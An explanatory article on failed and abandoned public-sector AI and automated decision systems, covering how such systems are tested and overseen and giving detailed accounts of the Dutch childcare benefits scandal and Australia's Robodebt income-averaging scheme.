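# Failed and abandoned public-sector AI projects and their lessons for AI agents

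## What counts as a failed government AI project, and how one is tested

Public bodies use software to assess taxes, pay benefits, select claims for fraud checks and, more recently, draft letters and summarise documents. When software makes or largely determines an official decision about a person, this is usually called automated decision-making. Some of these systems have wrongly identified people as owing debts. Others did the work worse than the staff already doing it, and a few were withdrawn without a published reason. People call all of these failed AI projects, although they have little in common and some of the best-known ones used no machine learning.

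### Four kinds of system

*Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (Boban, 2025), a testing framework for British government departments, divides AI systems into rule-based, machine-learning, generative and agentic. The division is useful because each kind fails differently.

A fixed-rule system applies written conditions. For example, an online form might grant help with a heating bill if income is below £20,000 and savings are below £5,000. Testers can check such a rule almost completely by trying applicants who meet both conditions, only one, or neither, and one who earns exactly £20,000. Software tests can confirm that the code follows the rule, but not that the rule follows the law. Robodebt, the Australian welfare-debt scheme, used a fixed rule.

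A risk-scoring model ranks people or applications by the predicted chance of error or fraud, so that staff know which to check. A housing office might use one to choose which twenty of today's claims to check again. The model derives its criteria from past cases instead of hand-written rules, so if inspectors used to concentrate on certain neighbourhoods, it can reproduce that pattern.

A generative assistant produces text on request. For example, a caseworker pastes in a forty-page submission and gets back a one-page summary. There is no single correct summary to compare it with, and a mistake may be a fluent, plausible sentence that is false.

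An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, using tools and acting on other systems. For example, when a resident writes to the council that they have moved, an agent might find their record, change the address, recalculate the housing supplement and send a letter. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition with four scales: how far the system works without direction, how directly it can affect its surroundings, how complicated its goals are, and how many different roles it can fill. An assistant that can send the emails it drafts is therefore already somewhat agentic. An agent that enters a wrong address changes the record immediately and may take several more steps before anyone notices, whereas a bad summary has no effect until somebody reads it.

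Real systems often mix these kinds. For instance, an office might suspend payment to everyone whose risk score is above a certain number, and that fixed rule may do more damage than the model that produces the score.

### Four ways a project ends

In the most serious cases, a harmful system runs for years before it is shut down. In Arkansas, a new algorithm cut the hours of home care that many people received under Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, describe one recipient who asked the state to turn it off and return to assessment by people. No one in the state could explain why that person's hours had been cut. Getting rid of the algorithm took three years, a campaign and a state court ruling.

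Some projects fail during a trial. An agency tries a tool on a limited scale, measures the results, finds them worse than what staff produce, and stops. The test has worked even though the project failed, and the public has usually lost little beyond the cost of the trial.

Sometimes a government stops a trial on principle. The tool may work well, but the government objects to the state using it on people at all. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), a study of cancelled systems in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand, found a number of places that had banned facial recognition, many of them apparently before the police there had used it. A ban in advance is the clearest example, since there are no results to object to. Better accuracy figures would not necessarily lead a government to reconsider.

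Some working tools close because something better or cheaper has appeared. For example, a ministry might build a chatbot for its staff, only for its office-software supplier to include one in the licence a year later. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, list cheaper and easier outsourcing among the reasons organisations drop AI systems, and they treat abandonment as neither good nor bad in itself. One can still ask whether the ministry should have built the chatbot.

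Failure rates that combine these endings are hard to use. The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* repeats an estimate that more than 80% of AI projects fail, double the rate for other projects. That would be a disaster if most of the failed projects were benefit systems in daily use, but acceptable if most were cheap experiments that ended early. The OECD itself encourages governments to fail quickly and learn from it.

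Many projects reach none of these endings. They start as a proof of concept, a small test of whether a technique can do the task, and never get past a pilot, a limited trial in real or realistic conditions that is supposed to inform a decision on adoption. Of nearly 1,500 uses of AI in European Union public administrations, 58% were still in planning, development or pilot, according to European Commission data cited by the OECD. Britain had a similar experience with a set of projects under the prime minister's patronage. The Government Digital Service's *What we learned from the Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme* (2026) reports that departments could run pilots well enough, but that moving beyond them was slow and took a lot of resources, partly because teams found it difficult to show value early.

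### Counting mistakes

Suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 claims, of which 3% are wrong. That 3% is the base rate, the share of all cases that have the problem. The office runs a risk-scoring model that flags 80% of the wrong claims and 10% of the correct ones. A confusion matrix is a table that sorts the claims into four groups, by whether the model flagged them and whether they were wrong.

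| | Claim is wrong | Claim is correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 240 (true positives) | 970 (false positives) | 1,210 |
| Not flagged | 60 (false negatives) | 8,730 (true negatives) | 8,790 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,210 flags, 970 are mistaken, or about four in five, even though the model catches 80% of wrong claims. This is because the base rate of wrong claims is low, so 10% of the correct claims is many more than 80% of the wrong ones. If 30% of the claims were wrong, the same model would flag 2,400 wrong claims and 700 correct ones, and fewer than a quarter of its flags would be mistaken.

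With base rate *b*, catch rate *s* and false-flag rate *f*, the share of flags that are right is *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*). Here that is 0.024 / (0.024 + 0.097), or roughly 20%. Engineers call this share precision and the catch rate recall. Overall accuracy is a poor guide because a model that never flagged anybody would be right on 97% of claims, while this one is right on 8,970 of the 10,000, or almost 90%.

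The model is still quite good at picking files to check. The 1,210 files it flags include 240 wrong claims, while a random selection of the same size would include about 36. But four out of five people it flags do not owe money, so much depends on human review, the requirement that an official check the output before it takes effect, and on whether that official has the time and information to disagree.

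In practice, the bottom row of the table is hard to fill in because offices seldom investigate claims the model didn't flag. The 60 false negatives would stay hidden unless staff also checked a random sample of unflagged claims, and 500 such checks would find only about three. For the same reason, the base rate is often a guess. An office can also make separate tables for men and women, or for citizens and foreigners, but it then faces competing definitions of fairness.

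### How agencies test a system

A confusion matrix suits outputs that are plainly right or wrong. But a summary can be accurate and still useless, and an agent can reach the right result through a step it had no authority to take. Officials often turn to benchmarks, which score systems on a standard set of tasks. Rystrøm and colleagues analysed 1,304 papers on benchmarks for agents, looking for ones that used realistic tasks, connected them into whole processes, were relevant to public administration, and reported cost and fairness alongside the success rate. No benchmark met all of these criteria. An agency that wants to know how a tool will perform in its own office has to try it there, and there are roughly five ways to do so.

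In a blind comparison, staff and machine do the same task, and assessors score the results without knowing which is which. This shows whether the machine's work is as good as the office's existing work, and it keeps the assessors' feelings about AI out of the scores, provided the style does not reveal which work is the machine's. The OECD also values comparison with people because it requires an office to find out how well its own staff perform. A blind comparison does not show whether officials would correct the machine's drafts in daily work or accept them unchecked.

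A user survey is the cheapest option. Staff try the tool for a few weeks and then answer questions about it, which can reveal annoyances that logs don't record. But the time savings they report are their own estimates, often from volunteers who were already keen on the tool, and there is usually no comparison group. A survey can therefore show that staff like an assistant without showing that the office gets more done.

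To find out whether an AI tool made a difference, evaluators measure output and compare it with that of a group without the tool. The comparison group provides an estimate of what would have happened anyway, which *Test and Learn* (Voisey, Crabolu and colleagues, 2026) calls the counterfactual. The UK Government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* recommends considering random assignment first, and notes that this is often easier with software than with something like a new building. Evaluators can randomise who gets access, who gets it early, or who receives training and encouragement while everybody has access. If they can't randomise, they can compare the change over time in an office that has the tool with the change in one that does not. They need baseline data from before the tool was introduced, but software can be introduced so quickly that nobody collects any.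 The comparison also covers only the outcomes that evaluators measure. An office may produce more letters per day, for example, while mistakes in those letters are discovered months later, on appeal. Because the technology changes fast, the guidance also recommends that evaluators state which model they tested.

Shadow mode means running a system on real cases without letting its output affect them. *Shadow mode deployments* (2020), an engineer's account of a customer-service system, describes how the software had the model decide whether to send an automatic answer, then logged the decision without acting on it. Staff judged a sample of the logged decisions by hand, which gave the team precision and recall on live data within days. This is close to ideal for testing a risk score, because the mistakes harm nobody, but it cannot show how staff or the public would respond to the output. It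 also fits agents less well, because an agent's second step depends on what its first step changed, and shadow mode prevents the first step from changing anything.

Only a live pilot shows how the whole process works, including tired officials, confused applicants and appeals, but its errors affect real people. Some errors also go undetected. When London's Metropolitan Police tried facial recognition on crowds between 2016 and 2019, it could count mistaken matches among the people its officers stopped, but it had no way to count the wanted people who walked past the cameras unrecognised. A good result may also not hold at a larger scale, at a later date or in a different setting, and under the UK Government guidance evaluators should ask whether it will. A careful pilot also has a stop rule, which is a condition for ending the trial that is set before it begins. Without one, officials can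 easily use a disappointing result to argue for a longer pilot.

### Who checks from outside

The agency controls all of these tests. If it skips them or ignores the results, someone outside the agency may still expose the fault.

- A tribunal hears one person's appeal against one decision, and can overturn that decision while the system behind it carries on.
- A court can declare the practice itself unlawful, for everybody.
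- An ombudsman investigates complaints of bad administration and recommends remedies, usually without the power to impose them.
- An auditor examines whether public money was well spent; Britain's, as the National Audit Office's *The challenges in implementing digital change* (2021) explains, works for Parliament and is independent of the government.
- A data protection authority supervises the use of personal data and, in many countries, can fine a public body or order it to stop.
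- A parliament can question ministers and officials in public, and can set up an inquiry.
- The press can publish what none of the others has asked about, provided that someone talks or hands over documents.

Most of these bodies wait for a complaint, an appeal or a leak, so they tend to act after the harm is done. But they do matter once a system is running. Of the 31 systems in Redden and colleagues' collection that governments cancelled after putting them to use, 17 had critical or investigative media coverage and 18 had a government review or a legal challenge.

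### Why the known cases are a biased sample

Failures become public when they hurt people who can complain, or when a court or newspaper takes them up. Other failures leave few records. Chappidi and Singh found 91 abandoned systems in a public database of AI incidents. Of these, 85% had already been in use when their owners dropped them, and ethical concerns played a part in 81. They also surveyed practitioners anonymously and collected 17 cases, 12 of projects that had stopped and 5 of projects that respondents thought should have. Ethical concerns came up in only 3 of the 17 cases, while development problems, such as unsuitable data or weak performance, came up in 14. Many of these projects had never reached a user. The survey is tiny and its respondents came through professional networks, so its proportions are unreliable, but the contrast suggests that public records miss many projects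 that fail during development. One of the 12 stopped projects was a chatbot for people applying to a public assistance programme, and an outsider cannot find out which agency, if any, ordered it.

Johnson and colleagues relied on public material for their 40 cases, and they suspect that organisations had motives beyond the reasons they published, including financial ones. Successes are also hard to follow. The OECD tried to trace projects from its earlier publications and found few updates on how the pilots had turned out. The known cases are therefore much better evidence of how systems fail than of how often they fail.

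It would help if agencies published more about their tests. *Field Testing Law Enforcement AI Tools*, a set of recommendations from advisers to the US government, proposes that federal agencies publish their field test plans and results even when they decide against the tool.

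## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, 2005 to 2021

For years the Dutch tax office wrongly accused parents of childcare benefit fraud and ordered them to pay back everything they had received. The scandal, known in Dutch as the *toeslagenaffaire*, affected tens of thousands of families and led the government to resign in January 2021. A machine-learning model helped choose which parents officials would check, which is why commentators often cite the scandal as a warning about algorithms. But officials also picked out many families without the model, and a strict repayment rule that involved no machine learning determined how much each family lost.

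### A benefit paid in advance

The benefit dates from 2005. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), it covers up to 96% of childcare costs for low-income families and 33.3% for high-income families, and parents pay the rest.

Toeslagen, the benefits branch of the tax office, pays this money before it knows exactly what a family is entitled to, then works out the final amount and reclaims any excess. Dutch benefits still work this way. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2025), a letter from the finance ministry to parliament, describes every monthly payment as an advance. The most detailed official account of the system is the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority. It explains that the office had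 to pay within eight weeks, usually before it could check anything, and that politicians had chosen this arrangement deliberately. Parents get the money when the childcare bill arrives, but an honest parent can easily end up in debt, for example if a child attends for fewer hours than planned.

The tax office treated many small faults as if the family had no right to the benefit at all. According to Amnesty International, a missing signature on the childcare contract was enough, as was a late or incomplete payment of the parents' own contribution. The office then reclaimed all the benefit it had paid and stopped future payments. It held that the benefits law did not allow a response proportionate to the fault.

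Suppose two families each have a childcare bill of €18,000 a year, and each leaves €120 of its own contribution unpaid.

| | Low-income family | High-income family |
|---|---|---|
| Share covered by the benefit | 96% | 33.3% |
| Benefit paid in advance | €17,280 | €5,994 |
| Family's own contribution | €720 | €12,006 |
| Debt if the office subtracts €120 from the costs and recalculates | €115 | €40 |
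| Debt if the office reclaims the whole year | €17,280 | €5,994 |

The low-income family owes 144 times the amount it failed to pay. It owes almost three times as much as the richer family for the same mistake, because it had received more in benefits. If the office reclaims three years of benefits instead of one, the debt is over €50,000.

The office also refused instalments to parents it had recorded as showing "deliberate intent or gross negligence". It recorded this, without looking at the case, against parents it had labelled as fraudsters if they had received more than €10,000 in a year or had to repay more than €3,000 in total. According to Amnesty International, the office used the €3,000 threshold only to get through thousands of requests for payment plans more quickly. Both families in the example would exceed that threshold if the office reclaimed a single year's benefits. The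 low-income family would have to repay its €17,280 at once instead of paying €720 a month for two years.

The office kept a separate fraud blacklist, called FSV, from late 2013 to early 2020. NL Times' *Dutch tax authorities seriously violated GDPR privacy law with blacklist* reports that the office refused payment plans to people on that list too.

### The turn towards fraud

The repayment rule became more dangerous when the government began looking harder for fraud in about 2011. In the "Bulgarian fraud" that followed, a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands, registered them at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and sent them home with a little cash. The loss was about €10 million, according to a case note from the University of Antwerp. The political reaction was out of proportion to that sum, and the tax office shifted its attention towards organised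 fraud.

Amnesty International adds that the office had to show that its new fraud detection methods recovered enough money to cover their cost. Officials therefore had a reason to reclaim as much as possible, whether or not the accusation was correct. Because the office reclaimed the full benefit, a trivial error by a poor family brought in more money than a serious one by a rich family.

### How the risk model worked

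In 2013 the tax office began using a risk-scoring model, which it called the risk classification model. The director of Toeslagen told the data protection authority that its purpose was to catch mistakes early, before they grew into large repayments at the end of the year. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens pieced together how it worked from internal documents, interviews and two visits to the tax office:

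1. Staff trained the model on past applications that the office had judged correct or incorrect.
2. The training produced a scorecard, which gave points for each of several dozen indicators. One was the distance between the family's home and the childcare. Another was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.
3. Every month the model scored all new applications and changes to existing ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The more an application resembled the incorrect examples, the higher its score.
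4. The 100 applications with the highest scores went to staff. The tax office described the cut-off slightly differently: staff checked in principle everything above 0.8, and then the highest scores below that.
5. An official checked the details, often by asking the parent for documents. The office could hold back the payment until the check was finished.

Applications that the office did not select for a check went through automatically.

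The official checking a case knew that the system had selected it, but not why. The reason might have been that the childcare was fifty kilometres from the parents' home, or that one parent had a foreign passport. Without knowing the reason, the official could not disregard it if it was bad or focus the check on it if it was good. The model also estimated the chance that an application was incorrect, rather than fraudulent, so an application with an honest mistake could get a high score.

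Amnesty International describes the model as self-learning, meaning it could change how it worked without anyone programming the change. In practice, the office seems to have retrained it at intervals with new examples. The authority obtained eight scorecards produced between March 2016 and April 2019, and indicators appeared on them and later disappeared.

Dutch citizenship was one of the indicators that the office dropped from the model. The director of Toeslagen said that not being a citizen raised an applicant's score but was never enough by itself for a high score. On the May 2018 scorecard, one value of the indicator was worth 8 points and the other −1. The 8 points presumably went to non-citizens, and also went to applicants whose citizenship was missing or unknown. The office removed the indicator in October 2018 because retraining had shown that it no longer helped to predict errors,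 not because it was discriminatory.

Citizenship has some bearing on the benefit, since foreigners qualify only if they live in the country lawfully, but the model had no indicator for lawful residence. It gave extra points to a French nurse registered in Utrecht who was clearly entitled to the benefit, as well as to someone with no right to be in the country. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that the office could have used less intrusive data, and that the citizenship indicator was unlawful and discriminatory. The government later argued to Amnesty International that taking citizenship into account was not the same as using nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty reasonably rejected this, since a model that separates Dutch people from everyone else distinguishes by nationality even if it ignores which other nationality a person has.

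### Group investigations

Other families came under suspicion because of the childcare agency they used. In 2013 the tax office set up a team called CAF to find "facilitators", people who organised benefit fraud for others. The team mostly investigated childcare agencies, and once it suspected an agency, it looked into the parents who used that agency.

These investigations began with a tip, which might come from the police, a municipal health service or another part of the tax office. For example, a childminder's recorded hours might not add up, or several people might have logged in to the benefits website one after another from the same internet address. Officials then ran database queries on the parents. One request covered about two dozen items on each person, including income, children, bank accounts and up to two nationalities. Staff counted the nationalities in a table, which they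 put in an internal memo.

CAF chose its cases without the risk model, but it sometimes looked up the scores of parents already under investigation to see whether many were high. Those scores partly reflected citizenship. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that using nationality in group investigations was also unlawful and discriminatory.

In two cases officials retrieved data on every applicant of a particular nationality. Amnesty International recounts that one case began with an alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality and led to an investigation of all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. Even if every person in the original alert had been guilty, they would have made up at most 2.5% of that group. An official selected the applicants by typing a nationality into a query, without using a learning algorithm.

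### How many families came by each route

A parent could therefore get into trouble if the model flagged the application, CAF investigated the childcare agency, or the office found a fault when it settled the year's benefit. The repayment rule applied in every case.

The finance ministry's headline figures count recognised victims but do not break them down by route. The routes overlapped, since CAF could look up a parent's risk score, and the blacklist could then keep the same parent from getting a payment plan. Some victims qualify for compensation only because they were labelled as having acted with intent or gross negligence, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of government answers to the lower house of parliament.

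The model is unlikely to have selected most of the victims. If it passed 100 applications a month to staff from January 2013 until the last scorecard in April 2019, the total was 7,600. By the end of 2025 the government had recognised 43,753 parents as victims. Even if every flagged application had belonged to a different parent and ended in a wrongful demand, the model would have selected about one victim in six. A more precise conclusion isn't possible, because the figure of 100 comes from one employee's statement, and the tax office's own description, with its cut-off of 0.8, allows for a larger number in some months.

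Many accounts merge these routes. The University of Antwerp case note describes an algorithm that looked for the slightest mistake in parents' documents, after which payments stopped automatically and the office reclaimed everything. But evidence from the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), shows that officials checked the flagged applications by hand. The privacy professionals' association IAPP lists second nationality among the model's indicators, and a press article in the AI Incident Database calls dual nationality a big risk indicator. The AP looked for second nationality in the scorecards and training results and did not find it. The model treated a Dutch citizen with a Turkish passport simply as Dutch. Officials did ask for second nationalities, but in the queries for group investigations.

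### What each check did

The tax office could have caught some of these problems before it used the model, but Amnesty International found that the office had not first assessed the risks to human rights. Once the model was in use, parents depended on someone noticing the harm.

Parents who appealed in court could lose even if they proved that the unpaid amount was tiny. According to the University of Antwerp note, the Council of State, the highest administrative court, ruled several times that the tax office was right to apply the benefits law without regard to proportionality. An appeal works as a check when officials depart from the rules, but these officials were following the rules as the court understood them.

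In 2016 and 2017, four public bodies, including the Court of Audit and the National Ombudsman, warned that the design of the benefits system could push people into serious financial trouble very quickly. According to Amnesty International, others, including whistle-blowers, lawyers and politicians, also raised the alarm, but the authorities did not act.

In August 2017 the ombudsman reported that the tax office had treated 232 families with disproportionate harshness. The report described the problem early and accurately, but it did not bind the tax office. In February 2018 the ombudsman opened a second investigation, into the risk profiles that the office used to select parents, and dropped it that December. During this investigation the tax office said that a second nationality was not a reason for selection, which was true of the model but left out the group investigations. The data protection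 authority asked for the papers from the abandoned investigation and learned from them that the tax office was storing second nationalities after all.

The data protection authority received its first tip in April 2017. Dutch News' *Tax office accused of racial profiling in daycare fraud investigations* (2019) names a childminding agency in Eindhoven and a daycare centre in Almere as the organisations that reported concerns. The agency noticed a tax official keeping records of parents with dual nationality. At the daycare centre, half the parents had lost their benefit, and almost all of them had foreign backgrounds.

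The authority put the allegation to the tax office, which replied in July 2017 that it held no data on the second nationality of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for checks. Both statements were wrong, and the director of Toeslagen did not correct them until April 2019. "We were misled several times," the authority's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, said when the report came out, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). A regulator that relies on written answers is easy to delay, and this one made progress once its inspectors went to the office in Utrecht and looked at the screens themselves.

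Press coverage brought the scandal to wide attention in 2018. In May 2019 the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws reported on the dual-nationality records, and members of parliament then demanded answers. An official advisory committee concluded in its reports of November 2019 and March 2020 that the tax office had deliberately sought out the limits of enforcement and gone beyond them.

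Parliament appointed its own committee of inquiry in July 2020. *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), the committee's report published that December, found that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. The entire cabinet resigned in January 2021. Ten months later, the data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the finance minister €2.75 million in its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021). According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the tax office should have deleted its data on dual nationality in 2014 but still held such data on 1.4 million Dutch citizens in 2018.

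A second parliamentary inquiry, which reported in February 2024, looked at fraud policy more broadly and criticised parliament more harshly. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) summarises its finding that members of parliament and the press had created a hype about fraud. Both had therefore encouraged a policy that they later helped to expose. The inquiry called those in power "blind to people, blind to justice and blind to people's rights", and warned that the same thing could happen again.

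### Victims and compensation in 2026

By 31 December 2025, 69,577 parents had applied for compensation and the government had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* (2026). Every recognised parent receives at least €30,000. The calculation includes 25% of the amount the parent lost, for material damage, and €500 for every half-year the problems lasted. About 60% of recognised parents received the minimum, and the average was €40,418. Further schemes cover debts, children and former partners.

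An initial quick check turned away about 14,800 parents whom a fuller assessment later recognised as victims. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 other parents had received compensation without being victims. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) attributes the estimate to seven people closely involved in the assessments and says that NRC also saw internal emails and memos. Senior officials and ministers had ignored several internal warnings about the problem, and the extra cases had delayed help for real victims. The ministry did not expressly deny the finding, but replied that nobody could give a sound number without reassessing every file. It does not intend to do so, or to ask for the money back. If NRC's sources are right, almost half of the officially recognised victims were not victims,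 and every comparison that uses the official total changes. With about 24,000 real victims, the upper estimate for the model would rise from the one in six given above to nearly one in three.

The operation is also slow and expensive. It had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, and the government has budgeted €11.3 billion in total. According to the Tweede Kamer document, courts had ordered the compensation office to decide a case by a certain date 17,937 times, and it had missed the date 14,083 times. By March 2026, about 19,000 parents had claimed compensation for additional damage, such as a lost home or job, and 3,300 of them had a settlement or decision.

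The government wants to finish the financial compensation by the end of 2027. Four out of five parents with additional claims choose to go through a foundation called SGH, which was settling about 300 claims a month in September 2026. *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (Dagblad010, 2026) reports that SGH needs to settle at least 675 a month for that date to remain feasible. The cost may also grow. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of an affected parent, and van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) have asked the government about the ruling in the parliamentary questions *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*.

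### Was it the algorithm or the law?

Amnesty International made the best-known case that a discriminatory algorithm harmed these parents. More careful than many summaries of its argument, Amnesty calls the model "a small but important" part of the scandal and does not blame it for all the harm. It argues that the model gave foreigners higher scores because of their citizenship, that a high score led to suspended payments and an investigation, and that the investigating official could then label the parent a fraudster. Parents could not defend themselves because the office would not tell them what they had done wrong. The data protection authority's findings support much of this, including the central claim that the citizenship indicator was discriminatory.

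The alternative view is that a harsh law and its enforcement caused most of the harm and that the model added to it. Without the model, CAF would still have investigated childcare agencies, because its cases began with tips. The office would still have found unpaid contributions when it settled each year's benefit, and the low-income family in the example would still have owed €17,280. If the office had used the model but not demanded full recovery, the family would have owed about €115. Foreign parents would still have faced more checks and more delayed payments than Dutch parents, which would have been unlawful discrimination and worth stopping for that reason alone.

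This comparison and the estimate of how many people the model can have selected both suggest that the law and its enforcement were the main cause of the financial ruin. The comparison also suggests that a more accurate model would not have helped much. Many of these parents were not false positives by the model's own standard, because their applications did contain an error. A more precise model would have selected more people with a missing signature, and the office would have ruined them too. Similarly, according to the University of Antwerp note, automating a flawed process magnifies its flaws.

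Human review, the safeguard people usually ask for, failed for related reasons. Officials reviewed the applications that the model flagged, but they did not know why it had flagged them. When a file contained a fault, the tax office and the court read the law as requiring full repayment.

The strict repayment law is only part of the explanation. It harmed only parents who were checked, so the choice of whom to check determined who was harmed. The cabinet admitted after the 2020 inquiry that the tax office had been more likely to investigate parents with a foreign or second nationality. Both the model and officials who searched by nationality contributed to this, and the Ghanaian case shows that officials could discriminate on a large scale with an ordinary database. Removing the citizenship indicator from the model in 2018 did not address those searches.

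The two kinds of discrimination may also have reinforced each other. The University of Antwerp note argues that officials' targeting of foreigners shaped the training examples, so the model learned to rate foreigners as higher risk. This is plausible for any model trained on an office's past findings. But if that targeting was the main reason the model used citizenship as an indicator, it is a little surprising that citizenship had stopped predicting errors by 2018. The tax office attributes that change to better public information and a better application form, which had reduced mistakes.

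To measure how much of the harm the model caused, researchers would need to link each applicant's citizenship and score to the result of the check and the amount the office reclaimed. Part of that record is missing because the office did not document how it trained the model before March 2016, and an employee who had run searches by nationality deleted them, citing privacy law.

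## How Robodebt calculated debts, 2015 to 2019

Robodebt is the common name for an Australian scheme that demanded repayment of welfare benefits from hundreds of thousands of people, often for money they did not owe. The Department of Human Services, which ran the benefits agency Centrelink, started it in 2015. The department's successor, Services Australia, lists four official names for the scheme up to late 2019, the best known being the Online Compliance Intervention. The scheme calculated debts by income averaging, which spreads a yearly or part-yearly income evenly over fortnights, regardless of what the person earned in each.

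### Fortnightly benefits and yearly incomes

Australian unemployment and student benefits depend on the recipient's income in each fortnight. Someone who earns nothing in March gets the full payment that month, even if they earned well in October, because the benefits are meant to help people when they need it. Recipients therefore report their earnings every fortnight.

The tax office normally holds only a person's total income for the financial year. Employers also report dates of employment, but these can be very rough. *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), an investigation by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, gives the example of a student who works for two weeks in each holiday. The employer may report one unbroken period from the first day of work to the last.

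If the yearly total is higher than the earnings a person reported to Centrelink, the person may have under-reported, or they may have earned the extra money in months when they were not on benefit and had nothing to report. Before Robodebt, the department treated such a discrepancy as a reason to look at the file. Its data matching found about 300,000 a year, and staff investigated the riskiest 20,000. A compliance officer checked the file, contacted the person and asked for payslips. If that failed, the officer could use legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. The department's guidelines allowed averaging only after every other method had failed, and warned that it would give a wrong result for many people who had worked for part of the year.

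### From data match to debt collector

The department launched the online version nationally in September 2016. According to Glenn and the overview in the Royal Commission's report, which barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces, it worked like this:

1. The department sent the tax office the names, birth dates and addresses of people who had received benefits. It got back the income that their employers had declared, and software compared this with what each person had reported.
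2. If the figures differed, the system sent a letter to the person's online government account or last known address. The person had 21 days to go online and "confirm" their income.
3. Online, the person could accept the employer's total or enter their pay for each fortnight.
4. If the person accepted the total or did not respond, the system spread it evenly over the period of employment that the employer had given. If the person filled in only some fortnights, the system spread the remainder over the others.
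5. The system recalculated the benefit for each fortnight and sent a debt notice for the difference. It added a 10% penalty unless the person had said that personal factors affected their reporting.
6. The department deducted the debt from current benefits or demanded repayment. It sent private debt collectors after people who did not respond, and could also take their tax refunds.

Many people did not realise that accepting a correct yearly total would lead to averaging. One of Glenn's cases, Mr S, was a casual security guard who said he had claimed benefits only when he had no work. He confirmed his yearly total because it was correct, and received a debt notice for $3,777.43. After he supplied more detail about his income, the department reduced the debt to zero.

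Under the scheme, officers no longer chose the riskiest files, because the department planned to pursue all the discrepancies it had stored since 2010–11. They also stopped asking employers for payroll records, and in most cases a person no longer calculated the debt or decided whether a penalty was fair. Staff who designed the letters left out the compliance team's telephone number so that people would have to respond online.

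Before Robodebt, the department had to gather evidence that someone had been overpaid. Robodebt moved the burden of proof to the recipient, who had to show what they had earned in each fortnight, sometimes five or more years earlier. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed, and former recipients had no legal power to make those still operating search their records.

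Automation was not the only problem. From July 2015, before the online system existed, staff worked through 100,000 cases under the new approach. They no longer contacted employers, and if a person did not respond or gave incomplete information, staff averaged that person's income by hand. In January 2017 the department added the compliance team's telephone number to its letters, and in February it began sending the letters by registered post and accepting bank statements. It kept averaging incomes after these changes.

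### The arithmetic of income averaging

Let *M* be the full fortnightly payment, *F* the amount of income that the agency ignores, and *t* the rate at which further income reduces the payment. A person who earns *y* in a fortnight is entitled to

*E*(*y*) = max(0, *M* − *t* · max(0, *y* − *F*)).

The Australian rules are more complicated but work in a similar way. With invented values of *M* = $400, *F* = $200 and *t* = 0.5, someone who earns $500 loses half of the $300 above the ignored amount and receives $250. The payment falls to zero at an income of $1,000.

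The law required the department to work out a person's entitlement for each fortnight from their income in that fortnight. If an employer gave the whole year as the period of employment, Robodebt instead divided the yearly income by 26 and used that average to calculate the entitlement for every fortnight.

Suppose a student earns nothing for 13 fortnights and correctly receives $400 in each, for a total of $5,200. The student then stops receiving the benefit and earns $26,000 over the other 13 fortnights. Averaging assigns $1,000 of income to every fortnight, even those in which the student earned nothing. Since *E*(1,000) is zero, the student's calculated entitlement is zero for the whole year, and the full $5,200 becomes a debt. With the 10% penalty, the bill is $5,720.

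The student would have had no debt if the employer had reported the exact dates of work, because averaging would then have put $2,000 in each working fortnight and nothing in the others.

The same formula gives different results for other people:

| Person | Actual earnings per fortnight | Averaged earnings | Real debt | Debt from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student on benefit for half the year | $0 on benefit, $2,000 off it | $1,000 | $0 | $5,200 |
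| Steady worker who reports correctly | $500 | $500 | $0 | $0 |
| Steady worker who reports only $300 | $500 | $500 | $2,600 | $2,600 |
| Irregular worker on benefit all year who reports nothing | $0 in half the fortnights, $400 in the others | $200 | $1,300 | $0 |

Averaging is correct for both steady workers because they earned *Y*/26 each fortnight. According to a summary of its findings released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, the Royal Commission accepted that averaging could be legitimate if other evidence supported it, such as a recipient's confirmation that their income had been regular. The irregular worker in the last row did under-report, but averaging misses the debt because it lowers their fortnightly income to the ignored amount. Glenn also found that averaging had worked in some people's favour.

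The typical benefit recipient does not have a steady income, though. People often claim because their work has stopped, and stop claiming when they find more. Casual workers, seasonal workers and anyone who had changed jobs during the year were therefore at high risk of being given an incorrect debt. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by the Royal Commission's expert Peter Whiteford, adds students to this group because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. The risk was higher still for people who had moved house and never saw the letter.

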